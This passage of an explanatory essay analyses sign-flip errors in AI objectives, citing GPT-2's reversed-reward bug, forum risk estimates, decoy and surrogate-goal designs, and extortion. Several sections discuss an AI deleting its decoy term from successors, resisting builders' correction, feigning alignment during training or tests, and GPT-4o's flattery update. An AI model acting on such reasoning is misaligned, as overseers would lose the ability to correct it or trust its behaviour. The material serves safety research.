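| Only the penalty | r + βK | Incoherent |
| R as a whole, and the penalty inside it | −r − βK | Natural, with the lowest possible ratings |

Reversing R as a whole turns the penalty into a bonus, so the model is rewarded for moving away from ordinary English. The second flip turns the bonus back into a penalty. Training then favors the texts people rate lowest, but only among those GPT-2 might plausibly have written.

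The method's formulas show how complete this reversal is. Ziegler and colleagues note that the ideal model under the intended objective gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). After both flips, this becomes ρ × e^(−r/β). For example, if the original GPT-2 gives two continuations equal probability, their scores are 1 and −1, and β is 0.5 (invented values), the intended model writes the better one about 55 times as often as the worse one. The reversed model inverts that ratio. The factor ρ is the same in both formulas and keeps the language natural.

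The researchers asked labellers to pick the most positive and happy continuation, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The reversed training favoured the text that labellers rated worst, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text rather than sad stories, however innocent the opening was.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop the production line when they see a defect, so that any labeller could halt a faulty training run. This would work if labellers rate the model's output while it trains, as they did in some of the experiments. In others, the labellers had finished before the reinforcement learning started, so they could not have stopped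 the run.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, gives almost the same account. Some popular versions are simpler. For example, Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* attributes the episode to a typo and a single minus sign. The refactor and the second flip matter, though, because they connect the episode to distance in design space. Two signs had to change before the text was both fluent and bad, but one edit changed both, so the second sign gave little protection.

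The case is limited as evidence. It is a one-paragraph anecdote, with no data on how often such bugs occur or how many others people caught before training. The model wrote only a sentence or two at a time, and anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the problem. Its output was the worst only by the labellers' ratings, which are a very small part of V.

### The estimates from 2020

In 2020 a LessWrong user named Anirandis cited the bug in a question titled *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug?* Most people who discussed such catastrophes had treated them as extremely unlikely, and Anirandis asked whether that was still reasonable.

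The main sceptic in the discussion, probably the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah, replied that people would turn such a system off because it would not learn fast enough to prevent them. Anirandis later named Shah as the person who had answered a follow-up question in a similar thread, although that doesn't settle who wrote each reply. The sceptic also wrote that OpenAI had turned its system off, but the training run had ended before anyone noticed the error.

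The reply persuaded another participant, whom Anirandis doesn't name, to lower their own estimate about tenfold. When asked for their original estimate, they recalled roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, which puts the new one at about 1 in 30,000. They still worried that an important AI might learn faster than expected, that the people in charge might be negligent, or that an unlucky coincidence might keep them from noticing in time.

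The sceptic then considered an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the negative of the intended goal. The sceptic put the chance that it kills everyone before people notice something wrong at under one in a million, and didn't go lower only out of caution about very small probabilities. The sceptic thought the system would most likely learn nothing, as had happened the many times the sceptic had made this mistake.

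These two estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, but they are not directly comparable. The sceptic assumed that the sign error had already happened and estimated the chance that it would cause extinction. The worried participant seems to have estimated the chance of the whole chain, including the error itself. The sceptic's figure therefore has to be multiplied by the probability that someone makes the error in an AGI project. If that probability were 1 in 100, the sceptic's figure for the whole chain would be below 1 in 100 million, more than 3,000 times lower than the worried participant's 1 in 30,000. The sceptic's figure is also for extinction, and the probability of a hyperexistential catastrophe, which is worse, should be lower still.

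Much of the disagreement depends on whether the AI is already capable when it receives the reversed objective. An AI that learns everything from that objective reveals its bad aims early, while it is still incompetent. But if builders "slot in" a written goal, as the sceptic put it, to a system that already knows a great deal about the world and takes the goal literally, a reversed sign makes the system pursue the opposite goal competently from the start. The sceptic agreed that a catastrophic bug seemed possible in such a system but seriously doubted that AGI would work that way. If it did, the sceptic thought, people should worry more broadly that they can't write down the right goal, since a sign error is only one way to get it wrong.

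Anirandis also asked whether a reversed AI might pretend to be well-behaved during training and act on its real goal after release. According to Anirandis, Shah answered that this was not really plausible, because an AI needs time to learn how to deceive. It might happen if the AI had separate modules for its abilities and its goal, and the abilities were in place first.

GPT-2 fell between these two cases. It already wrote fluent English before OpenAI started the reinforcement learning, so the reversed model could quickly produce coherent text of the wrong kind. But it acquired its goal over many rounds of training, rather than having a finished one inserted, and that left time to notice the reversal. The sceptic's figure for a system that starts from nothing therefore doesn't cover the one documented case, and nobody in the exchange gave a figure for systems of this intermediate type.

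The participants also disagreed about whether one in a million is small enough to ignore. The sceptic compared acting on such a figure to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens something unimaginably bad unless you hand over a few dollars. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to oblige you to pay. The sceptic would give the mugger's claim about a one-in-a-million chance of being true and still refuse, partly because it's hard to know whether you could make a million such statements and be wrong only once. The worried participant replied that their concern had a concrete basis, since the error had already happened at a major AI company and greater care might lower the chance only by a factor of ten or so.

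The sceptic expected such bugs to happen again without much effect on the world. Both thought someone would probably catch the error in time, but they disagreed about the remedy. The worried participant thought it would take little effort, perhaps an extra hour of checking the code. The sceptic replied that the people who need convincing are the engineers who will write the AGI's code, and that warning them about this scenario might make them dismiss other concerns about AI. All of these numbers are personal judgements, not estimates derived from data on software faults.

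They also don't transfer directly to current AI systems, because today's language models hold no explicit V. No single sign among a trained model's many numerical settings reverses what the model does. The online essay *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* treats the idea that a programmer must give an AI a formal goal as a relic of the time when people mostly pictured advanced AI as an explicit utility maximiser. People now ask for code in ordinary language, and the models are good at inferring what they mean. A sign can still go wrong in the reward that shapes a model during training, as it did with GPT-2. Someone could also leave a "not" out of a written instruction, but a model that understands the context may recognise the mistake, while an AI that applied a formula literally would not.

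### Ordinary safeguards and what they miss

Tomasik mentions several established protections, including error-correcting memory, which can detect and repair a flipped bit. This largely protects against cosmic rays, but not against a programmer's mistake, because the memory will store a wrong sign as reliably as a right one.

Simple checks are more useful against human error. A tester can use the objective to score a clearly good outcome and a clearly terrible one, and see which gets the higher number. This exposes a full reversal, so a sign flip is among the easiest errors to test for. A partial reversal is harder to find. In the example, an AI that maximises f + 10t still ranks flourishing above paperclips, and only a test that includes torment reveals the fault. The error may also be in the planner rather than the objective. If the planner's code treats the score as a loss, it will choose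 the plan with the lowest V, and a test of the objective alone will miss the error.

Testing the whole system also catches this, as long as the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. One LessWrong participant warned that an AI might realize it is being tested and that its judges would dislike its real goal. The participant thought it would be very bad news to see a headline saying that AGI had turned out well aligned whatever the sign of its utility function.

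Tomasik also suggests that independent teams could each write down the objective and compare versions to find an error in any one of them. If one team reverses a sign, its version will conflict with the others on almost everything. But separate teams can still make the same error, for example if they rely on the same mislabelled data. The comparison also can't catch a fault introduced later, in the code that passes the agreed objective to the planner.

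The sceptic's argument depends largely on catching errors early, and people's record of doing so is mixed. One participant pointed out that computing time is expensive, so companies have a financial reason to keep training runs going while their staff sleep. A later case at OpenAI shows that a bad reward can affect a released model even when people check it first. In a lecture on training models with human feedback, Lambert describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Standard tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

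This was not a sign flip, and a full reversal would have been much easier to see. The case mainly shows that testers can miss faults they have not thought to measure. If an error reversed only one of an objective's many terms, the result might look more like the flattery than like GPT-2's explicit stories.

Anirandis came to worry most about errors after release, when testing is over, and credits this example to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer. A programmer changes the meaning of a yes/no database entry but forgets to update every program that reads it. If one of those programs is an AI that keeps learning from the database, it starts to work against the measure it was supposed to improve. For instance, the entry might once have meant that a customer was satisfied and now mean that the customer complained. The AI's behavior reverses without a memory fault or any change to the AI or its objective.

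Anirandis objected that checking tools would catch such a change. Another participant pointed out that cloud computing companies also have careful developers and automated tests, yet configuration and human errors still cause a large share of their major failures. This participant argued that every safeguard fails some of the time and that disasters happen when several fail together. A third participant thought the comparison with ordinary software was misleading. They argued that if people are still changing the critical parts of an AGI while it runs, the project is already in trouble for other reasons, and that a competent team would pay special attention to the few places where a flip could be catastrophic.

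Even on that view, the design's safety depends on the team finding all of those places. Anirandis wanted a protection that works whatever causes the flip, ideally a utility function that leads to nothing worse than death when an AI minimises it. Yudkowsky's proposal of this kind is to add a decoy term to the objective, which makes some harmless thing count as the worst possible outcome.

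## Objectives whose opposite is harmless

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when an agent maximises it and no bad outcomes when an agent minimises it. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) includes the question and two possible answers. If such a function exists, builders would not have to find every place where a flipped sign could reverse the agent's objective.

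A useful objective needs a good outcome at its maximum and a harmless one at its minimum. V has a good maximum but the worst possible minimum. A function that gives every outcome the same number has a harmless minimum, but maximising it does no good. A useful objective also has to rank the outcomes in between sensibly, because an AI often can't reach the maximum and has to choose among the rest.

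### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

Yudkowsky considers giving the AI the objective U = V + W, where W is the decoy term. In his example, the harmless thing that W ranks last is a piece of paper with a particular number on it. The number is 17 plus the SHA256 hash of "Nopenopenope". SHA256 is a standard formula that turns any text into a number of up to 78 digits, so nobody is likely to write this one down by chance. If a cosmic ray then reverses U, the AI fills the universe with these sheets of paper, which Yudkowsky considers no worse than filling it with paperclips. This meets a weaker standard than Miles's, since everyone still dies.

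Others came up with the idea independently. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it in 2017 under the name "surrogate goals". They mainly wanted to protect agents against threats. Yudkowsky considered both threats and flipped signs, but raised the idea only to explain why it fails.

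The earlier example with 100 units of resources, where V is f − 10t (flourishing minus ten times torment), shows what the decoy does. If W subtracts 20 for each unit of resources that goes into the sheets (s), then U = f − 10t − 20s. The effect of an error depends on which part of U it reverses.

| What the error reverses | What the AI maximises | What it makes | Score under V |
|---|---|---|---|
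| Nothing | f − 10t − 20s | Flourishing | 100 |
| All of U | −f + 10t + 20s | Sheets | 0 |
| Only V | −f + 10t − 20s | Torment | −1,000 |
| Only the torment term | f + 10t − 20s | Torment | −1,000 |
| Only W | f − 10t + 20s | Sheets | 0 |

The decoy works when the error reverses all of U, because the AI then scores 2,000 by making sheets and only 1,000 by making torment. If only V changes sign, sheets still score worst and torment now scores best, so the decoy does not prevent torment. The last row shows a failure that the decoy introduces. Only W changes sign, and the AI destroys everything to make paper, whereas without W it would have made flourishing.

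Whether an error is likely to reverse V alone depends on how the builders construct the objective. If V comes from a network trained on human ratings and W is a separate line of code, a mistake in the ratings can reverse V without changing W. In OpenAI's 2019 accident, though, one bug reversed the signs of both the learned part and the added part of a similar formula. Instead of adding W separately, builders could train the network to rate the sheets below everything else, so that swapped ratings would reverse both parts. That still wouldn't help against an error that affects only the ratings of torment.

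The decoy can also fail when the whole of U is reversed, if its disvalue has a limit. Yudkowsky's wording makes the existence of one sheet the worst thing that can happen, but his prediction that the AI will make endless sheets requires each new sheet to make things worse. Suppose the first unit of sheets scores −2,000 and further units add nothing. The reversed agent gains 2,000 by making one unit and 990 by putting the other 99 units into torment. Under V, this outcome scores −990, so the decoy has prevented 1% of the harm. Baumann makes a similar point about threats, using a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as the decoy. He suggests that the disvalue should grow without limit with the size of the sphere, because an all-or-nothing decoy would let the threatener add a threat against something that matters.

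Another version would fix the total score at −2,000 if a sheet ever exists, whatever else happens. A reversed agent would make one sheet and gain nothing from torment. But if anyone wrote the number on a piece of paper while the AI was working properly, every future would score −2,000, and the AI would have no reason to prefer flourishing to torment.

So the decoy's disvalue has to grow with the resources used and stay larger than the disvalue of any torment the same resources could produce. If the decoy is worth −20 per unit, a reversed agent that discovers a torment worth −30 per unit will switch to it. In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, an essay on his website, Baumann describes a related problem with adding a rule against causing suffering to an AI's other goals. If the value of those goals has no upper limit, the rule must be infinitely strong to work reliably. Likewise, if V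 has no limit on how bad a unit of resources can be, no finite weight makes the decoy safe.

The sheets also have to compete for every resource that torment could use. If they need a lot of matter but hardly any energy, a reversed agent could use its matter for paper and its spare energy to simulate minds in pain.

Even when a decoy works, the reversed agent still prefers torment and will produce it when doing so barely interferes with pursuing the decoy. Suppose 5 of the 100 units must go into machinery for making paper, and the machinery runs equally well with or without suffering minds. A paperclip maximiser would have no preference, but the reversed agent would choose the suffering minds, and the outcome would score −50 under V. This is far better than −1,000 but worse than the paperclip benchmark.

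### Armstrong's two excellent outcomes

The other answer that Baumann quotes comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher. Take two excellent outcomes, B1 and B2, and define

U(B1) = 1, U(B2) = −1, and U = 0 for everything else.

An agent that maximises U aims for B1, and one that minimises it aims for B2. B2 could be the same flourishing future as B1 with a statue facing the other way. Unlike the decoy, U would then answer Miles's question as he asked it, because even an AI that minimised U would aim for an excellent future.

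Armstrong adds that this holds only under certain assumptions about which probabilistic combinations of worlds an agent can create. The agent maximizes the probability of B1 minus the probability of B2 and is indifferent among all other outcomes. Suppose V assigns 100 to B1, 90 to a future nearly as good, and −1000 to universal torment. One plan gives a 90% chance of B1 and a 10% chance of the nearly as good future. Another gives a 91% chance of B1 and a 9% chance of universal torment. Armstrong's function scores the plans 0.90 and 0.91, so the agent chooses the second, even though the first is worth 99 under V and the second is worth 1.

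The function is therefore safe only if the agent can bring about either outcome with near certainty. If a reversed agent could get at most a 1% chance of B2, it would take that chance whatever happened in the other 99% of cases, neither seeking nor avoiding torment. The same is true of the AI that works as intended. This flaw is worse than any in the decoy, because the decoy doesn't change V's ranking.

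Near certainty is also hard to get. If B1 is one exact history of the universe, an agent can almost never produce it, as the theorem of Marklund and colleagues implies for any single outcome with low attainability. If B1 is a broad class of good futures, the agent will aim for whichever one is easiest to secure, and a loophole in the description could let in a future that isn't good.

Armstrong also described a version that keeps the ranking. Let X be a trivial feature of the world, such as a switch, that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. Let N be an ordinary utility function with values from 0 to 1. The AI maximises X × N, so it sets the switch to 1 and makes N as high as it can. If an error reverses the objective, it sets the switch to −1 and still makes N as high as it can.

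In the running example, N could be (V + 1,000) / 1,100, which scores flourishing at 1, paperclips at about 0.91 and torment at 0. The AI makes 100 units of flourishing with either sign. This is the best result of any proposal here, but it depends on two conditions.

- The AI must be able to move the switch after the error occurs. If the switch is stuck at 1, a reversed AI maximises −N and makes torment. And if someone holds it at −1 while the AI is working properly, the AI also maximises −N.
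- N must never be negative. Adding a constant to an ordinary utility function changes nothing, but here it matters a great deal. If a programmer forgets the 1,000 and uses V itself, the AI can score 100 with flourishing and the switch at 1, or 1,000 with torment and the switch at −1. It chooses torment, although no sign has flipped. A newly discovered torment worth −30 per unit would have the same effect even with the 1,000 in place, unless the builders also put a floor under N at zero.

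The switch therefore protects against one error but makes another catastrophic. It also fails if the error reverses V before the programme calculates N, just as the decoy fails when only V changes sign.

### Counting happiness and ignoring suffering

In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares what happens after a sign flip to AIs with three different moral views. Classical utilitarianism and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, both rank a universe of torment last, so a flipped AI with either view would aim for one. "Positive utilitarianism", on which only happiness matters, ranks a universe without happiness last. Reversing it gives an AI no reason to create suffering, and Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for the view.

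In the running example, a happiness-only objective is f, and its reverse is −f. Paperclips and torment both score 0 under −f, so the reversed AI is indifferent between them. This requires the builders to measure happiness on a scale that stops at zero. If they use one scale running from agony to bliss, an AI that minimises it will try to cause agony.

Tomasik explains that when something is already rare, there is little room for it "to go down". Most possible futures contain few paperclips compared with how many an AI could make, so a paperclip maximiser with its goal reversed would remove relatively few. For anyone who wants less suffering, the same rarity makes a reversed goal much more harmful. He supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering could then remove at most that millionth, but one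 with a flipped sign would create nearly all the suffering that is possible. On this calculation, which he calls simplistic, making an AI oppose suffering does more harm than good once the chance of a flip exceeds one in a million. He thinks concern for suffering is probably quite positive among people who can research such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AGI's goals.

The calculation depends on how much suffering an AI would create if its objective gave no weight to suffering. Gloor thinks it could be a great deal. He argues that without an explicit preference against suffering, an AI would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. An AI that values only happiness has no reason to give up any happy minds to prevent suffering. An AI that weighs both happiness and suffering might still accept much incidental suffering if happy minds counted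 for enough, but Gloor suggests that it might be able to avoid most of this suffering by giving up, for example, no more than 15% of the happy minds.

Suppose a new process turns the 100 units into 110 units of happiness and 50 of torment. The happiness-only AI adopts it because 110 is more than 100. An AI that maximises V would reject it, because the result under V is 110 − 500 = −390, which is far worse than paperclips. The happiness-only AI causes this outcome without any sign error.

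Let p be the chance of a sign flip and q the chance that such a process exists. If a reversed happiness-only AI settles for paperclips, the happiness-only objective has the higher expected score under V when 1,000p is greater than 490q(1 − p), which means a flip must be at least about half as likely as the process. The more worried participant in the 2020 discussion put the chance of a catastrophe from a bug at roughly 1 in 30,000. At that figure, the happiness-only objective scores higher only if the chance that the process exists is below about 1 in 15,000. Incidental suffering requires only a useful process that happens to cause pain, even if the AI has no fault, so the happiness-only objective looks like the worse choice.

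Tomasik similarly concludes that the safest moral view depends on which error occurs. In his MisconfiguredMinds scenario, an AI fills the universe with minds that it wrongly takes to be happy. A negative utilitarian AI would avoid this because it would not try to create happy minds, while a positive or classical utilitarian AI probably would try to.

### Why the AI might delete the decoy

The decoy keeps V's ranking of ordinary outcomes, which makes it the most attractive of the three proposals for an AI that has to make hard choices. Yudkowsky's main objection is that the AI would remove the decoy. He calls U = V + W a rare special case of a utility function that isn't reflectively consistent, meaning an agent with this function would not choose to keep it unchanged in itself and its successors.

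An agent normally protects its goals because it judges any proposed change to them by the goals it has now. The standard illustration, in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser refuses to become something else because its future self would make fewer paperclips.

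An agent's current goals sometimes favour changing its utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, list three such cases that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had described. The agent may prefer its utility function to have a particular form, want to save the resources needed to store it, or get better treatment from others who can see what it wants. They focus on the last case and give three conditions for it. The agent must expect the change to bring better results by its old function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see its function at least partly. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the universe would probably leave its function alone.

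W is an exception even for an AI without rivals. Nobody would make the sheets for their own sake. They would appear only because W is in the AI's objective, if someone used them to threaten the AI or if the objective's sign flipped. An AI that understands this can see that a successor without W would be much less likely to lead to the sheets being made, which is what the AI most wants to avoid.

The running example shows why the AI and its builders disagree. Suppose the AI with U = f − 10t − 20s is designing a successor, and the sign of the successor's objective has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping.

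| Successor's objective | What a flipped successor makes | Expected score under U | Expected score under V |
|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | Sheets | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| V | Torment | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| V + W and a new decoy at −30 per unit | The new decoy | 99.9 | 99.9 |

People judge by V, so they prefer a flipped successor that makes sheets. The AI judges by U, which scores 100 units of sheets at −2,000 and 100 units of torment at −1,000. It therefore prefers a successor without the decoy to an unchanged one. Building that successor would restore the design that the builders were trying to avoid. The proposal can't avoid this disagreement, because W can draw a flipped agent away from torment only if U scores the sheets below torment.

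Baumann mentions the possibility in the last row. Besides removing the decoy, the agent might protect the sheets with a new one. He treats this as another sign of instability, and it might be one if threats are the concern, since every successor would want a further replacement. For sign flips, however, the new decoy gives the best result under both U and V. The AI would choose something that V doesn't count and U doesn't otherwise count, so a flipped successor would produce an outcome no worse than paperclips.

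In this model, an AI that can design its successors well and fears a sign flip would add a decoy even if its builders had given it plain V. An AI too weak to redesign itself would keep whatever W its builders gave it. As Arbital notes, an agent that wants to keep its goals also needs some skill at modifying itself to succeed. Yudkowsky's objection is most serious for an AI between these two, which can delete a troublesome term but doesn't find the better replacement. The objection would also apply if adding a new decoy had serious drawbacks. These conclusions come from a small model, and nobody has tested them on a real system.

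### A decoy event that would happen anyway

As a repair, Yudkowsky suggests that W could single out a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the normal course of history. Deleting W would not prevent these events, but a successor that still dislikes them will stop them, so the AI has a reason to keep W.

He gives no example, but a coin that comes to rest on its edge would work. This happens occasionally, nobody minds, and an AI could prevent it with few resources by rounding the edges of coins. Suppose W scores these coins at −20 per unit of resources, 0.1 units' worth would occur without intervention, and preventing all of them takes 0.5 units. A successor without W would let the coins land on edge and lose 2 points under U, while one with W would use 0.5 units to prevent them. If the chance of a sign flip is 1 in 1,000, keeping W scores 97.4 under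 U and dropping it scores 96.9, so the AI keeps it.

If the probability of a flip is 1 in 100, keeping W scores 78.5 and dropping it scores 87.0. The AI deletes the decoy whenever it thinks a flip is more likely than about 1 in 670, so the repair works best when a flip is unlikely and there is less need for the decoy.

A larger weight makes this worse because it increases the harm from a reversed successor more than the benefit of preventing a few natural cases. At −40 per unit, the AI deletes the decoy if the chance of a reversed successor is above about 1 in 850, while at −11 it keeps the decoy up to about 1 in 170. Builders who want the AI to keep the decoy should make it only slightly worse than the worst torment they can foresee. But if there were an unforeseen torment slightly worse than the decoy, a reversed AI would produce that instead.

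Yudkowsky is concerned about how much effort the repair would draw, and writes that W needs a weight at which the AI spends a little on easy prevention without neglecting V. The coin example meets this condition, since the AI spends half a unit. But suppose 10 units' worth of coins would fall without prevention, and each unit spent on prevention stopped only 0.1 units' worth. Each of those units would gain 2 points under U, against 1 point for flourishing, so the AI would spend all 100 units on coins. Reducing the penalty to less than 10 points per unit would stop this, but the decoy would then fail because a reversed agent would prefer torment. Builders can't solve the problem with the weight alone. They also need an event that is rare and easy to prevent, but that an agent could produce without limit.

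Baumann instead recommends an event so rare in nature that the AI never has to think about it outside a threat, so that the decoy doesn't interfere with its real goals. In a follow-up essay, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), he points out that if an agent never devotes resources to its decoy, observers have little evidence that it cares about it. This is a problem for threats, because the threatener has to believe the agent cares about the decoy, but not for a sign flip, where no one has to be convinced.

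Some experimental evidence on interference comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language-model agents an extra goal of preventing people from burning money. They wanted the agents to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat, and otherwise to behave as before. To check, they included situations in which an agent could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. Both prompting the models with a description of the goal and training them further on examples had strong unwanted side effects for some models and some tests.

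The method with the fewest side effects hardly changed the model. Surrounding software had the model check for a threat to burn money, translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation with no mention of the extra goal. This suits threats, but it would not protect against a reversed objective. The model has no general dislike of burning money, so a reversal would not create a liking for it that could act as a decoy.

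### Baumann's reply

Baumann accepts that the modified function is not reflectively consistent but doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. He suggests that the agent could commit to keeping the modified function, for instance by caring about this for its own sake. Such an agent would fall under Omohundro's exception for agents that prefer a particular form of utility function, and its preference would keep it from changing the function.

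In the example with a flip probability of 1 in 1,000, a penalty of 3 points for any change to the objective is enough to make the AI prefer to keep U unchanged. Keeping U scores 97.9, while deleting W scores 95.9 and adding a new decoy scores 96.9 after the penalty. The AI cannot avoid the penalty by deleting it too, because it judges that change by its current objective. If a flip reverses the whole objective, the penalty becomes a reward of 3 points for changing the objective. The decoy still works because this reward is much smaller than the 1,000 points the reversed agent would lose by switching from sheets to torment.

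In theory, then, a commitment answers Yudkowsky's objection. But the size of the penalty depends on how likely the AI thinks a flip is, and at 1 in 100 it would have to exceed 20 points. A penalty for any change also discourages good changes. Baumann concedes in a footnote that it isn't clear how to implement the commitment, and that forbidding all changes may be a mistake if the agent later discovers other reasons to change. The problem is worse for builders, since they may be the ones who find the mistake, and the AI would have one more reason to resist their correction.

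Baumann also proposes a "dormant" decoy, which would count only when someone makes a threat. He thinks an agent that still has its original goals would have no incentive to remove the trigger. But if the sign of an AI's objective flips when no one is making a threat, the decoy has no weight and the AI would pursue torment.

His other reply relies on updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses the best overall policy, a rule for how to respond to every possible input, and follows it without reconsidering what is best each time. If the best policy is to treat threats against the decoy as seriously as threats against the things the agent values, the agent will do so without any W in its objective. There is then no W to delete, so the question of reflective consistency doesn't arise.

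This works for threats but not for sign flips. A threat reaches the agent while its values are still intact, so it can decide in advance how to respond. But the agent's objective is plain V, and a single error can turn it into −V, which changes the standard by which the agent chooses its policy. The agent could resolve to make harmless sheets if its sign ever flipped, but after the flip it would judge that resolution by −V and drop it.

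## Threats aimed at the worst outcome, and surrogate goals

An AI that pursues V without error can still make the worst outcome more likely, because it gives others a reason to threaten it with that outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, builders have aligned an AI on V but aren't certain it is immune to extortion. The most effective threat against the AI is then to bring about the minimum of V, so anyone who wants something from the AI has a reason to prepare that outcome. Extortionists sometimes carry out their threats, which here would produce the worst outcome.

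### A button that costs $500

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on Baumann's website, gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values money in proportion to the amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
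| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice doesn't press it | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Paying costs Bob $1,000, and refusing costs him $10,000 if Alice presses the button, so he should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would press it. But once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. If Bob knows that she cares only about money and that nobody else is watching, he should expect her to back down.

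Alice therefore has to make the threat believable. She might have a reputation for ruthlessness to protect, or she might set up a machine that presses the button unless Bob pays. With the machine, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if she thinks the chance that he pays is above one third. If that chance is one half, Alice expects to gain $250, while Bob expects to lose $5,500, mostly because he has an even chance of losing everything. Neither of them wants the machine to press the button, but it will if Alice has misjudged Bob.

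The threat is less attractive to Alice if Bob can retaliate. In the essay's example, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to use it, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and she should make the threat only if she thinks the chance that he pays is above 71%. The essay suggests that retaliation, for instance through the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

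### From money to the minimum of V

Bob can't lose more than he owns, which limits what Alice can demand. An agent that pursues V can lose far more, because V also depends on what happens to resources that others own.

In the running example, each unit of resources scores +1 as flourishing, 0 as paperclips and −10 as torment. Suppose an AI is using 100 units for flourishing. An extortionist with 20 units, and no interest in anyone's suffering, demands 30 of the AI's units. If the extortionist could only destroy flourishing, one unit for each unit it used, the AI would lose at most 20 points by refusing and would never hand over 30. If the extortionist threatens to turn its 20 units into torment, the AI could lose 200 points by refusing, so it should hand over the 30 units if it thinks the extortionist is more than 15% likely to follow through.

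The extortionist can demand more if it threatens something worse. With a torment worth −30 per unit, the threatened loss is 600 points, which is enough to demand everything the AI has. So even an extortionist that doesn't care about suffering has a reason to look for whatever V ranks lowest. If the AI refuses the original demand and the extortionist carries out its threat, the world scores 100 − 200 = −100, which is below the paperclip universe.

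Baumann thinks the extortionist might be another AI. A system that controls important financial or economic resources would be a tempting target. If it also infers human preferences from people's behaviour, the most effective threats against it would be threats to violate those preferences, such as by killing people. Neither he nor Yudkowsky estimates how often this would happen.

### What the extortionist has to believe

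As Baumann points out, extortionists choose threats based on what they believe the AI's goals are. An AI that pursued V while everyone took it for a paperclip maximiser would face threats about paperclips. It is more dangerous for an extortionist to wrongly believe that an AI cares about torment, because the AI will ignore the threat and an extortionist who has already committed to it will carry it out. A design without V therefore protects against extortion only if potential extortionists know that the AI lacks V.

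An AI could also remove the incentive to threaten it by refusing every threat, provided that others know it will. *Factors of extortion scenarios* examines this with two agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The target might commit to refusing, and the threatener would foresee this and make no threat. But the threatener might equally well commit to following through, and the target would foresee that and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution and leaves open which side benefits from better prediction. It also describes an argument that poor prediction is an advantage. If an AI can predict a human perfectly and the human can't predict the AI, the human can commit first, and the AI will know that the commitment is real.

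Refusal is also expensive when it fails to deter. If Bob always pays, each threat costs him $1,000. If he always refuses, he loses $10,000 whenever someone threatens him anyway and follows through. Against extortionists who always follow through, refusing is therefore better only if it prevents more than 90% of threats. If the harm were a thousand times the demand, it would have to prevent more than 99.9%. (This comparison is too kind to paying, because it leaves out the further extortionists whom a payment would attract.)

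Extortionists can already learn what people dread from history books, criminal trials or horror fiction, or just by asking, so V wouldn't necessarily tell them anything new. They gain leverage when an agent controls resources and will give them up to prevent those outcomes. People with resources already offer that leverage, and an extortionist could threaten an AI's owners even if the AI had no notion of torment. An AI that acts on V makes the problem worse if it controls much more than its owners could hand over, or if its statement of V is exact enough to identify outcomes worse than anyone has imagined.

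### The platinum sphere

A surrogate goal is meant to redirect threats rather than prevent them. In Baumann's example, the target wants money but cares more about survival, so someone could demand money by threatening to kill them. The target therefore adopts a strong new wish that nobody ever make a platinum sphere of one exact size. A threatener who believes this can demand the same money by threatening to make the sphere instead. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the sphere gets made and nobody dies. Yudkowsky's decoy term would deflect threats in the same way, since extortionists would threaten to make the sheets of paper.

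In the case of Alice and Bob, suppose Bob hands his decisions to an agent that dreads Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as it dreads her pressing the button. Alice now threatens to burn the money, and the agent still pays half the time. She still expects to gain $250, because burning the money costs her the same as pressing the button. Bob's expected loss falls from $5,500 to $500, because he now loses only the payments. The surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion or keep a malicious agent from profiting from it, and Baumann recommends combining it with other measures.

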